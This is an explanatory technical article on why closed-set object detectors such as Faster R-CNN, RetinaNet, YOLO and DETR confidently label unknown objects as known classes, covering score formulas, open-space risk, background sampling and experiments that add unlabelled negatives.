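# Why object detectors confidently label unseen objects as known classes, and what this costs in deployment

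## What is an object detector, and what is the error?

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a set of boxes. Each box has a class name, such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers fix the list of class names before training. A detector that can output only the classes on its list is called a closed-set detector. The classes on the list are its known classes, and any other object is an unknown object.

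Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) give what has become the standard example of this error in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Elephants are not among those classes. On a photograph containing an elephant, the detector returned the labels "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. A user could not recognise the error from these scores, because a real cow could easily get 0.96 too.

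This is an open-set error, a detection that gives an unknown object the name of a known class with enough confidence for the detector to report it. Some papers call it a hallucination. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues measured it in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), presented at a robotics conference in 2018, and treated the general behaviour as familiar from earlier research. They tested an unmodified detector on computer-rendered rooms in which 100 of the 182 kinds of object were missing from the detector's list, and it made 18,331 open-set errors. That count includes every reported box that matched no known object, so some of the boxes may lie on bare wall. Dhamija and colleagues then turned the problem into a formal task with its own test protocol.

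*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) finds that CAT, a detector built to flag unknown objects, still frequently labels them as known classes. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) describes a newer method that compares all the candidate boxes on one object and makes their labels agree. When the evidence wrongly favours a known class, this step can delete the correct "unknown" response and keep the wrong label.

### From image to labelled box

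*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps by which the detector of that name processes an image. The detector first rescales the elephant photograph so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. Convolutional layers then convert the photograph into a feature map, a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 cells for a typical picture. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers computed from the pixels around it.

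The network places nine reference boxes, or anchors, on every cell, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 boxes per image. For each box, a small sub-network computes a correction to its position and size, and an objectness score for whether it contains an object. Ren and colleagues define objectness narrowly, as membership in the set of known classes rather than background. Background is everything in the training images that the detector learns not to report. An elephant should therefore score low, but it evidently scored high enough to pass to the next stage.

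Many anchors land on the same thing, so the software next removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which keeps the higher-scoring box where two overlap heavily. About 2,000 candidate regions remain, and the 300 or so highest-scoring ones move on to the second stage, which Ren and colleagues took from Ross Girshick's *Fast R-CNN* (2015). This stage pools the part of the feature map under each candidate into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the candidate's features. Further layers compute two outputs from these features. One is a probability for each known class plus one for background, which the softmax function forces to sum to 1. The other is a set of four numbers per class that adjusts the box once more.

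With PASCAL VOC there are 21 probabilities, and none of them belongs to elephants. The only correct answer available is a high probability for background. The cow output received 0.96 instead. (The 0.93 for "horse" must come from a second candidate region, since two probabilities from the same softmax cannot add up to 1.89.)

Finally, the software discards every detection with confidence below a threshold, then removes duplicates again from the rest. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) notes that the threshold is usually chosen to give the best accuracy on test images of the known classes, so unknown objects do not affect the choice.

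Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and score a dense set of boxes directly. One of them, RetinaNet, computes an independent yes-or-no score for each class, so a region showing a person on a chair with a cat can score high for all three. The YOLO versions that Dhamija and colleagues examined compute an objectness score before the class scores, and the objectness score was also high for many unknown objects. The third family uses transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its first member, DETR (2020), has a fixed number of learned "queries", each of which produces one box with either a class or the label "no object". Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, so duplicate boxes don't need to be removed. Detectors in all three families choose class names from a fixed list.

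### Measures and datasets

To mark a detection right or wrong, an evaluator has to decide whether its box lies on the object. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the annotated box divided by the total area they cover. The customary minimum for a match is an IoU of 0.5, which two equal boxes have when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

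Precision is the share of reported detections that are right, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. With TP for correct detections, FP for wrong ones and FN for missed objects:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all known classes. On PASCAL VOC, Montoya and colleagues measured an mAP of 48.7% for Faster R-CNN, 54.7% for YOLOv8 and 70.4% for RT-DETR, a fast descendant of DETR. These scores reveal very little about how the detectors handle objects outside the known classes, such as elephants. Dhamija and colleagues argue that the standard tests include too few unknown objects and count a box on an unknown object and a box on random texture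 as the same kind of false positive.

Two further measures show how well a score, such as the detector's confidence, separates known objects from unknown ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen detection of a known object scores higher than a randomly chosen detection of an unknown one. FPR95 is the share of unknown-object detections accepted when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of known-object detections. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5 and an FPR95 of 95%, while a perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0%.

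Both numbers have a blind spot, which Montoya and colleagues document. They take in only the boxes that the detector reported. When a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes ran on one set of everyday photographs, 59% of the images produced no box above the threshold, so the published AUROC and FPR95 for that set rested on the other 41%. The measures also treat every box in the "unknown" images as a detection of an unknown object, whether or not it lies on one. (Researchers have separate measures that count open-set errors directly.)

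The driving scenes and everyday photographs come from a pairing that *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced and many later studies copied. Two datasets supply the known classes and two supply the unknown objects.

| Dataset | Classes | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 20: people; six animals (horse, cow, sheep, dog, cat, bird); seven vehicles (car, bus, train, motorbike, bicycle, boat, aeroplane); six household items (chair, sofa, dining table, television or monitor, bottle, potted plant) | Training: everyday known classes |
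| BDD100K (Berkeley DeepDrive) | 10: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light, traffic sign | Training: known classes for driving |
| COCO | 80: the VOC classes and 60 more, among them elephant, zebra and bear | Testing: source of unknown objects; many detectors also train on it |
| OpenImages | 600, among them fox, jaguar and camel | Testing: source of unknown objects |

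Researchers call objects of the training classes in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution (OOD). Du and colleagues checked their OOD images by hand for known classes, but Montoya and colleagues still found people in them, and dining tables where only the cutlery and food were labeled, so some of the detections scored as errors were correct. Montoya and colleagues cleaned the image sets again for their own benchmark.

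COCO, by contrast, leaves many objects unlabelled. For *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023), annotators labelled almost everything in 504 COCO images that contained no VOC class, and found 1,655 unknown objects, more than three per image.

### Kinds of unknown object

*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) sorts classes by what the training images contain. Known classes have labels. Known unknowns appear in the training images without labels, so the detector learns during training to ignore them as background. For example, a VOC photograph of a dining table probably shows forks and glasses, which have no VOC labels. Unknown unknowns appear nowhere in the training images, so the detector has had no chance to learn to ignore them.

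Under this scheme, only a mislabelled unknown unknown is an open-set error, while a fork reported as a bottle is an ordinary closed-set mistake. The distinction is sensible but takes a lot of work to apply. Miller and colleagues had to hold out 5 of the 20 VOC classes and 30 of the 80 COCO classes, and delete every training image containing a held-out class. Sheep were one of the five held-out VOC classes, and when their Faster R-CNN later ran on a picture of sheep, it reported cows and horses with confidences of 98%, 93% and 90%.

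Dhamija and colleagues added a category, the mixed unknown, because ordinary photographs can contain both known and unknown objects. Annotators draw boxes only around objects on the list, so unknown objects can appear unlabelled in the training set, as *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out. Strictly speaking, one elephant behind a labelled person would make elephants a known unknown. When researchers train a detector on VOC as it stands and test it on COCO, they cannot easily tell which unknown classes appeared in the training images, so their count of open-set errors will usually include both classes that did and classes that did not. This wider count is more common and closer to what matters to users, who see a wrong name on an unlisted object either way.

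Unknown objects also differ in how much they resemble a known class. For a detector trained on VOC, a zebra is a near unknown because it looks like a horse, which is one of the 20 classes. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) uses the zebra as the typical case. A wrench is a far unknown because it resembles none of the 20 classes.

### Errors that look similar

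In an open-set error, an object's class is not on the detector's list, the predicted box lies on that object, and the detector assigns the box a known class with confidence above the threshold. A failure that lacks any one of these conditions is a different kind of error and often has a different remedy.

If no box on the object clears the threshold, the detector ignores the object. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, the detector reports a mistaken "car" and leaves the camels in the picture without a box. They argue that overlooking an unknown object can be as hazardous as misnaming it. But the two failures are separate, and raising the threshold to reduce wrong names tends to make the detector overlook more objects.

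A detector can also draw a box where there is no object, known or unknown. Dhamija and colleagues show an example in which a detector labelled plain background "train" with 0.86 confidence.

Confusion between known classes is harder to tell apart from the open-set error, because the output can be identical. Suppose a detector trained on all 20 VOC classes labels a sheep as a cow. It has a "sheep" output but gives "cow" a higher score, so training on more or better photographs of sheep may well fix the error. The detector that Miller and colleagues trained without sheep produced the same wrong label, but it had no "sheep" output and so could not have labeled the animal correctly.

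In bad conditions, a detector can mislabel an object it normally recognises. Dhamija and colleagues give the example of a detector that labels a known object in snow or rain as "bottle", with confidence of up to 0.95. They call such unfamiliar views of familiar classes "unknown knowns" and exclude them from their study of unknown objects.

Adversarial inputs are images that someone constructs to fool a network. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), Bendale and Boult point to generated images that no human would assign to any particular class but that networks classify with high confidence. They trace both this error and the misnaming of unfamiliar objects to the same closed list of answers. The two errors differ in the source of the image, since the elephant appeared in an ordinary, unaltered photograph.

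## Why is the score high when the object belongs to no known class?

For each candidate region, a detector's last layer computes one raw score, or logit, per class as a weighted sum of the region's features. A fixed formula then converts the logits, which can be any number, into confidence scores between 0 and 1. Neither of the two commonly used formulas measures how closely a region resembles the training images, so an unfamiliar object can get nearly the same confidence as a familiar one.

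### Softmax and sigmoid

Faster R-CNN and DETR use softmax. Writing z_c for the raw score of class c, and summing over every output k, background included:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. RetinaNet uses the sigmoid function, which converts each raw score separately:

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c))

Suppose a detector with the 20 PASCAL VOC classes processes a photograph of a horse. The raw scores (invented for this example) are 9 for horse, 2 for cow, 1 for background and −1 for each of the other 18 classes. The exponential of 9 is about 8,103, while the exponentials of the other 20 scores add up to 16.7. Softmax therefore gives "horse" a probability of 8,103 / 8,120, or 0.998.

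Now suppose the picture shows a zebra, and the horse score drops to 5 while the other scores stay the same. The exponential of 5 is 148, less than a fiftieth of the earlier value. But the exponentials of the other scores still total only 16.7, so the softmax probability for horse is 148 / 165, or 0.90. A sigmoid would turn a raw score of 5 into 0.99.

| Region | Horse | Cow | Background | Each of the other 18 | Softmax for horse | Sigmoid for horse |
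|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 9 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
| Zebra | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Zebra, all scores 4 below the horse's | 5 | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

The last row shows that subtracting the same number from every raw score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A zebra may look only moderately like a horse, but if its raw scores for horse, cow, sofa and background are all lower than a real horse's by the same amount, it gets exactly the same confidence as the real horse. Bendale and Boult suspect the same effect in images constructed to fool a network. The probability of one class can rise merely because the raw scores of the others fall, which shrinks the denominator.

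The sigmoid has no such denominator, so a low score for "cow" can't raise the confidence in "horse". Its weakness is that it flattens out, so raw scores as different as 5 and 9 both end up above 0.99. The example doesn't imply that RetinaNet makes worse errors than Faster R-CNN, since two separately trained networks would not produce the same raw scores. In the examples that Dhamija and colleagues show, RetinaNet labelled an unknown object "cow" with a confidence of 0.77, below the 0.96 that Faster R-CNN gave the elephant.

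Confidence, then, measures how strongly the network prefers one known class over the others, not how typical the object is of that class. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, explain that a standard network learns the probability of a class given an image, whereas a generative model learns how probable the image itself is. A photograph can be very improbable as a picture of any known class, and the network can still assign one class a much higher probability than the others.

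The list also includes background, which formally covers zebras, so softmax does not force the detector to make this error. If the background score were 7 instead of 1, the detector's confidence that the zebra is a horse would be 0.12. The error comes partly from the raw scores and partly from the softmax formula, which turns a modest lead in raw score into a confidence close to 1.

### Four families of classifier

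Dhamija and colleagues sort detectors into four families by how the classifier handles regions that contain nothing of interest. Each family mislabels unknown objects as known classes in a slightly different way.

The first family uses softmax with no background class. OverFeat, an early detector, slid a window across the image and classified every position as one of the known classes. The class probabilities had to add up to 1 even when the window covered a lawn. In the worked example, removing the background output raises the zebra's confidence only from 0.90 to 0.91, because background had so little of the total probability. The lack of a background class did more harm on empty scenery, where every available label was wrong. These detectors produced so many false detections that researchers stopped using them.

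Fast R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector SSD have a background class, and DETR has a similar "no object" class. Most DETR queries match no object, so Carion, Massa and colleagues divided the weight of those cases in training by ten to keep them from outweighing the rest (*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, 2020). These detectors label an unknown object as a known class when that class has a high raw score and background does not. The background score for an unknown object, such as a zebra, depends on which background examples the developers chose for training.

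The first stage of Faster R-CNN may filter out fewer unknown objects than its objectness score might suggest. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that the detector selects candidate regions by rank, with no minimum score. An elephant can therefore reach the classifier with a low objectness score, as long as it outscores enough of the other regions in the same photograph. In a picture of an elephant on a plain, few other regions may score higher.

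The third family asks a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The original R-CNN did this with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two groups of examples with a boundary, and RetinaNet does it with sigmoids. There is no background output. The right response to a zebra is a low score for all 20 classes, so a single high one is enough to cause an error. If each of the 20 outputs had a 2% chance of wrongly scoring high on an unknown object, and these chances were independent, at least one would do so about a third of the time. (They are not independent in a real network, because all the outputs use the same features.)

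RetinaNet starts training with a low score for every class. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), which introduced RetinaNet, adds a constant b to each raw score and initially sets b to −log((1 − π)/π), where π is a small starting probability. If π is 0.01, b is about −4.6, and every region starts with a score of about 0.01 for every class. The detector then has to learn features that raise a score. This may well keep scores low for a blank wall, but a zebra has many of the features that raise the score for "horse".

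The early YOLO detectors belong to the fourth family, which computes objectness first. Their developers described objectness as the probability that a region contains a known object. Dhamija and colleagues consider it a generic score for the presence of any object, because it is also high for many unknown objects. The detector normally multiplies objectness by the class score. With an objectness of 0.95 and a "horse" score of 0.99, a zebra gets a final "horse" score of 0.94. The high objectness is reasonable because an object is present, but multiplying by it barely lowers the mistaken class score.

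### When background has the highest score

Standard Faster R-CNN can report an object in a region even when background has the highest probability. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.fast_rcnn* shows how this happens in Detectron2, a widely used library of detectors. The program applies softmax to all the outputs, deletes the background column, and compares each remaining probability with the confidence threshold separately. For example, if a region has probabilities of 0.60 for background, 0.30 for cow and 0.10 for horse, and the threshold is 0.25, the program reports a cow with a confidence of 0.30, although background is twice as probable. A detector with a background class could avoid this by discarding any region where background has the highest probability.

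Detectors leave the safeguard out because a background veto would throw away good detections. According to Dhamija and colleagues, background often has a higher probability than the correct class even when the object is known. Wu and colleagues tried the veto on Faster R-CNN and measured its effect on the ordinary test images for two sets of known classes.

| Known classes | Background veto | Precision | Recall | mAP |
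|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | No | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.402 |
| PASCAL VOC | Yes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.391 |
| BDD100K | No | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.264 |
| BDD100K | Yes | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.252 |

Judging by these figures, the veto removed about half of the false detections and about 7% of the correct ones on PASCAL VOC. On BDD100K it removed more than half of the false detections and about 11% of the correct ones. The concern about losing known objects is therefore justified, but at the threshold used here the veto removes only a minority of them. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, and losing one correct detection in nine may be unacceptable in a driving system.

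The experiment does not show how many open-set errors the veto prevents, because its measurements don't separate these errors from others. Wu and colleagues found that most of the boxes the veto removed were near the edges of the picture, on small or half-hidden objects, or in poor light, and that the false detections among them were mostly badly placed boxes. Some of the removed boxes may have been on unknown objects, since a second detector with a longer class list found objects outside the 20 classes in 8.7% of the VOC test images.

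Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so if background has the highest probability, no other class can have more than 0.5. The veto can therefore only remove detections with a confidence of 0.5 or less. It can't remove the zebra at 0.90 or the elephant at 0.96, because background has a lower probability than the predicted class in both cases. A veto can remove the most confident errors only if something else, such as further training, first raises the background score.

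### Open-space risk

The families share a weakness that researchers described before deep networks became dominant in object detection. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues considered a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. Each image is a point in a space of features, and the classifier draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the other animals. Everything on the dog side is labeled "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that falls on that side gets the label too.

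They call the region far from all the known training examples open space, and define the open-space risk of a classifier as a ratio:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the region assigned to the class that lies far from any training example of that class.

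Suppose the training dogs fill a disc of radius 1, S is a disc of radius 10, and the boundary runs through the middle of S with the dogs on one side. The dog side has an area of 50π and the dogs occupy π of it, so the open-space risk is 49/50, or 98%. If S has a radius of 100, the risk is 99.98%. If a classifier accepted only points inside a closed curve around the dogs, the area it labels as dog would stay the same size however large S became.

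Scheirer and colleagues then define open set recognition as minimising the open-space risk plus a weighted measure of the errors on the training data. Standard training minimises only those errors. Bendale and Boult show that softmax does not make up for this omission, because any increase in the highest raw score raises the probability of that class. The region with a confident label therefore extends as far as the raw scores can grow. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that a background class and one-versus-rest training both help detectors reject some unknown objects, but that neither bounds open-space risk.

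Open-space risk explains well how a far unknown, such as a wrench, can get a confident label, but it is less helpful with near unknowns. Its definition measures volume, so a region of feature space that no photograph will ever map to counts the same as one that photographs map to every day. Scheirer and colleagues present this as only one possible definition. The definition also doesn't specify how to measure distance or in which space. If a network maps zebras close to horses, a zebra is not in open space, and a closed boundary around the horses would include it. Bendale and Boult, who built a classifier with bounded open-space risk, concede that it is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one.

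### A theorem about inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result that is sometimes treated as the full explanation of why neural networks are overconfident. The result applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These networks may also contain convolutional, fully connected, residual and pooling layers, and they end in a linear layer followed by softmax.

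Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Then, for almost every input x, the probability that the network gives some class on the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

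The proof follows a straight line from the origin through x and beyond. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there, each raw score changes at a constant rate as α increases, and the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so that class's probability approaches 1. With two classes, equal constant terms and a difference in rates of 0.1, the probability is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. "Almost every" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the highest rate.

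Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident predictions, only delays the result, because the differences between the scores still grow without limit. Softmax alone does not cause the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues prove that the opposite happens in a radial basis function network, whose raw scores depend on the distance to stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, the raw scores approach zero and softmax gives every class about the same probability, which would be just under 0.05 with 21 outputs.

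The theorem guarantees high confidence in some class, but in a detector that class could be background, which would be the correct answer. Rashid and colleagues note that there is no guarantee that an ordinary "none" class will or won't score highest. They obtain a guarantee by adding a class whose raw score grows with the square of the features, so that it eventually exceeds the score of every known class. For sigmoid outputs, the same argument about straight lines shows only that each score tends to 1 if its raw score rises and to 0 if it falls, and all of the raw scores may fall.

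DETR falls outside the theorem for a different reason. Rashid and colleagues show that layer normalisation, a step that rescales the features to a standard size, keeps the later raw scores bounded however large the input becomes. Carion and colleagues apply such a step just before DETR's output layers. DETR can still make confident errors, because a bounded raw score can be high enough for a confidence of 0.99, but unlimited growth in the scores cannot explain them.

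The most important limit, which Hein and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so a photograph cannot be scaled without limit. They tested how much this matters by multiplying random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1, and most of the results were no longer valid images. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. The mechanism can therefore produce overconfidence in valid images, but these images are harsh noise that no camera is likely to record.

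A second experiment in the same paper is closer to the zebra case. Hein and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network to give all ten classes equal confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to provoke a high score. The average top confidence on ordinary noise fell from 0.825 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the training images, it fell from 0.80 to 0.26. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs from other classes, it stayed at 0.764. These networks were classifiers without a background class, so the numbers do not carry over to detectors. Still, the result is strong evidence that overconfidence on noise and overconfidence on everyday unknown objects have different causes.

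A detector can confidently label a zebra as a horse without producing an extreme raw score. A zebra photograph has ordinary pixel values and is close to the training data, with four legs, a mane and perhaps the same grass as in many pictures of horses. For a softmax confidence of 0.90, the exponential of the horse score must be nine times the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. In the worked example, a horse score of 5 is enough, well below the 9 for a real horse. The features that zebras share with horses can produce such a score, and the confidence will be high as long as the background score stays low.

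## Why does training on background not teach a detector to reject new objects?

An image classifier trained on 20 kinds of object may never see a picture of anything else, but a detector's training photographs all contain many regions with none of its known classes. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, estimate that these background regions can outnumber labelled objects by 70 to 1 in detectors that classify a limited set of candidate regions, and by 100,000 to 1 in detectors that slide a window across the whole image. These negative examples may still not teach a detector to reject a new object such as a zebra, because they are far less varied than their number suggests and many of them show no complete object.

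### How detectors choose their negatives

Faster R-CNN chooses negatives by their overlap with labelled boxes, regardless of what they contain. In its first stage, an anchor is positive if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7, or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is negative if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3, and training ignores the anchors in between. Ren and colleagues also leave out anchors that cross the edge of the image, which reduces the total from about 20,000 to about 6,000. The program then draws 256 anchors at random, at most half of them positive, and makes up any shortage of positives with negatives. If an image has 10 positive anchors, the program draws 246 negatives, or about 4% of those available.

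The second stage originally followed a stricter rule, taken from Fast R-CNN. Each training step used 64 candidate regions from each of two images. Of each 64, 16 were positives, with an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object. The other 48 were negatives and had to have an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with a labelled object, on the assumption that regions partly covering an object, such as a horse's head or the back half of a car and some road, are the hardest to tell from it. An unlabelled zebra standing on its own in a training image overlaps no labelled box, so the classifier never received it as a negative.

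Later versions sample background more widely. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020) gives Faster R-CNN's default as 512 candidate regions, with three negatives for every positive, or 384 negatives. Shrivastava and colleagues dropped the lower limit of 0.1 on overlap with a labelled object. Their method computes the training loss, a measure of error, for all of the roughly 2,000 candidates in an image and trains on those with the highest loss, which soon excludes easy background such as sky and grass.

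RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, doesn't sample at all. It trains on all of its roughly 100,000 anchors per image and treats those with an IoU below 0.4 as background. To stop easy background from dominating, *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* changes the loss for each anchor to

loss = −(1 − p)² log p

where p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. (The full formula also has a constant weight, which is the same for all negatives.) Suppose an anchor on the sky has a "horse" score of 0.01, so that p is 0.99. Its loss is about 0.000001. An anchor on an unlabelled zebra with a "horse" score of 0.9 has a p of 0.1 and a loss of 1.87, nearly two million times as much. With the ordinary loss, −log p, the zebra would count only about 230 times as much as the sky. RetinaNet should therefore learn quickly from a zebra in the background, but only if the training images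 contain one.

### Many negatives, few kinds of object

Dhamija and colleagues give grass, trees and sky as examples of what a detector learns to ignore. A thousand anchors on one lawn are a thousand negatives, but they probably teach the detector little more than a handful would. The kinds of object that could appear in front of a camera are unlimited, and Dhamija and colleagues point out that no dataset can sample them all. They call it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject types of object that were not sampled in training.

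Training reduces errors on the sampled regions and places no direct constraint on others. Suppose one network responds with "horse" to anything that has four legs, a mane and a long head, while another also requires a plain coat. If the training images contain horses, cows, fences and lawns but no zebras, both networks make no mistakes and have the same loss. Their outputs differ only on zebras, so the training data provides no basis for choosing the second network over the first, and adding another million lawns would not provide one.

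The same reasoning suggests why the background score stays low for a new object. A network can learn from the sampled negatives to associate background with even textures, cut-off shapes and the lack of a clear outline. An elephant in full view has none of these features, and it has legs and a head like several known classes. Training has not linked that combination to background.

### Objectness carries over to new objects

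The first stage of a two-stage detector is trained to find only objects of the known classes, but it also finds many unknown objects instead of discarding them before they reach the classifier. *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports a test of this with the proposal network of Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, on LVIS, a dataset with many classes. The measure was average recall, the share of labelled objects covered by a fixed number of proposed boxes, averaged over several IoU requirements. With 100 boxes per image, a network trained without the test classes reached 39.3%, against 41.1% for one trained with them. With 1,000 boxes, the figures were 55.6% and 57.0%.

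Wang, Mahajan and Ramanathan (2020), in *What leads to generalization of object proposals?*, trained Faster R-CNN on 432 classes from OpenImages and tested it on 50 others, including zebra, rabbit and piano. The first stage had an average recall of 55.0% on the unseen classes, compared with 60.4% when training included them. The second stage's boxes had an average recall of 69.4%, compared with 76.9%. The detector can assign only its 432 training labels, so it has no correct label for a box that fits a zebra well. The test counts the best 100 boxes at any confidence, so it does not show how many would pass a normal threshold.

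Objects of different classes probably share the features that distinguish them from scenery, such as a closed outline and contrast with their surroundings. When Wang and colleagues replaced all 432 class names with the single label "object", average recall on the unseen classes fell only from 64.2% to 61.7%. A network evidently needs little information about classes to learn where objects are.

Objectness carries over to some unseen classes better than others. When Wang and colleagues removed all vehicles or all clothing from training, recall for the missing group fell sharply. Recall fell less when they removed animals or food, perhaps because toy animals and food containers were still in the training images. Objectness therefore works best on unknown objects that resemble known ones, which are also the most likely to get a high score for a known class.

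Training on only a few classes may teach a detector a narrower kind of objectness. *Learning to Segment Object Candidates via Recursive Neural Networks* (2016) took proposal methods trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and tested them on a much wider range of ImageNet categories. Faster R-CNN's proposal network performed far worse there, possibly because it had overfitted to those 20 classes. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* also attributes proposal networks' failure to find unknown objects to overfitting on the training classes. This fits the better results from LVIS and OpenImages, where training covered many more classes. A detector trained on 20 classes probably misses more unknown objects than one trained on 432, but the elephant labelled "cow" shows that some are still detected and labelled as known classes.

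### Unlabelled objects have the opposite effect

Training images also contain unlabelled objects (known unknowns), and the sampling sometimes picks them as negatives. According to *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021), this can lower the objectness of new objects as well. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) attributes missed objects to the mistaken assumption that unlabelled regions contain no objects.

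*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) removed a random 10% of the labels from a dataset and checked how often the detector found the unlabelled objects just before and just after training on their images. The detection rate dipped right after each exposure, then recovered, and rose overall during the first five passes through the data. The detector was apparently relearning the objects from labelled examples of the same classes. An unlisted class has no labelled examples, so any recovery would have to come from similar known classes, as when labelled horses raise the scores of unlabelled zebras.

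This may be why suppression is incomplete. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) uses a proposal network that still places high-confidence boxes around unlabelled objects in its own training images, and takes those boxes as examples of a new "unknown" class. *Improved Region Proposal Network for Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection* (2023) finds that a detector is likely to recognise some unlabelled objects if they resemble its training classes.

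The choice of negatives may affect how strongly training suppresses unlabelled objects. On ten COCO classes absent from the training labels, RetinaNet's average recall was 3.5 points below Faster R-CNN's, compared with 2.4 points below on the known classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that focal loss penalises RetinaNet heavily for every unlabelled object, while Faster R-CNN's random sample of negatives misses most of them. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because they had removed the training images in which those ten classes were labelled, so only objects that the annotators overlooked could have had this effect, and the two gaps differ by only 1.1 points.

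Researchers who want a detector to find every object treat suppression as a fault. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* pastes labelled objects onto artificial backgrounds made from patches so small that they are unlikely to contain another object. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* uses regions that almost certainly contain no object as negatives. In a closed-set detector, higher objectness for new objects could well lead to more wrong labels. Suppression turns these open-set errors into ignored objects. If this account is right, adding unlisted objects to the training images without labels should reduce open-set errors.

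### Adding the missing negatives

He, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with YOLO detectors in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, and Wu and colleagues later extended the experiment to Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. They started with detectors already trained on the ten BDD100K driving classes. For each class, they used suggestions from a large language model to choose similar categories outside these ten. They took about 2,000 images of these categories from Caltech 256, whose photographs each centre on one object. They used a text-prompted detector to search every image for the known classes and discarded any image in which it found one.

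They continued training the YOLO detector, YOLOv10, for 20 passes through the original and added images together, with the classification loss

L = L_train + λ L_added

L_train is the usual loss on the original images. L_added is the loss on the added images, where everything counts as background, and λ sets its weight. For Faster R-CNN, mistakes on the added images counted ten times as much as mistakes on the original ones.

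The test used 1,000 images of near unknowns and 1,000 of far unknowns, all from OpenImages. No category appeared in both the added images and the test. The table gives the number of boxes each detector reported with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Detector | Near unknowns, before | Near unknowns, after | Far unknowns, before | Far unknowns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 | 133 (−81%) | 666 | 85 (−87%) |
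| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 394 (−85%) | 1,634 | 242 (−85%) |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 967 (−69%) | 1,220 | 426 (−65%) |

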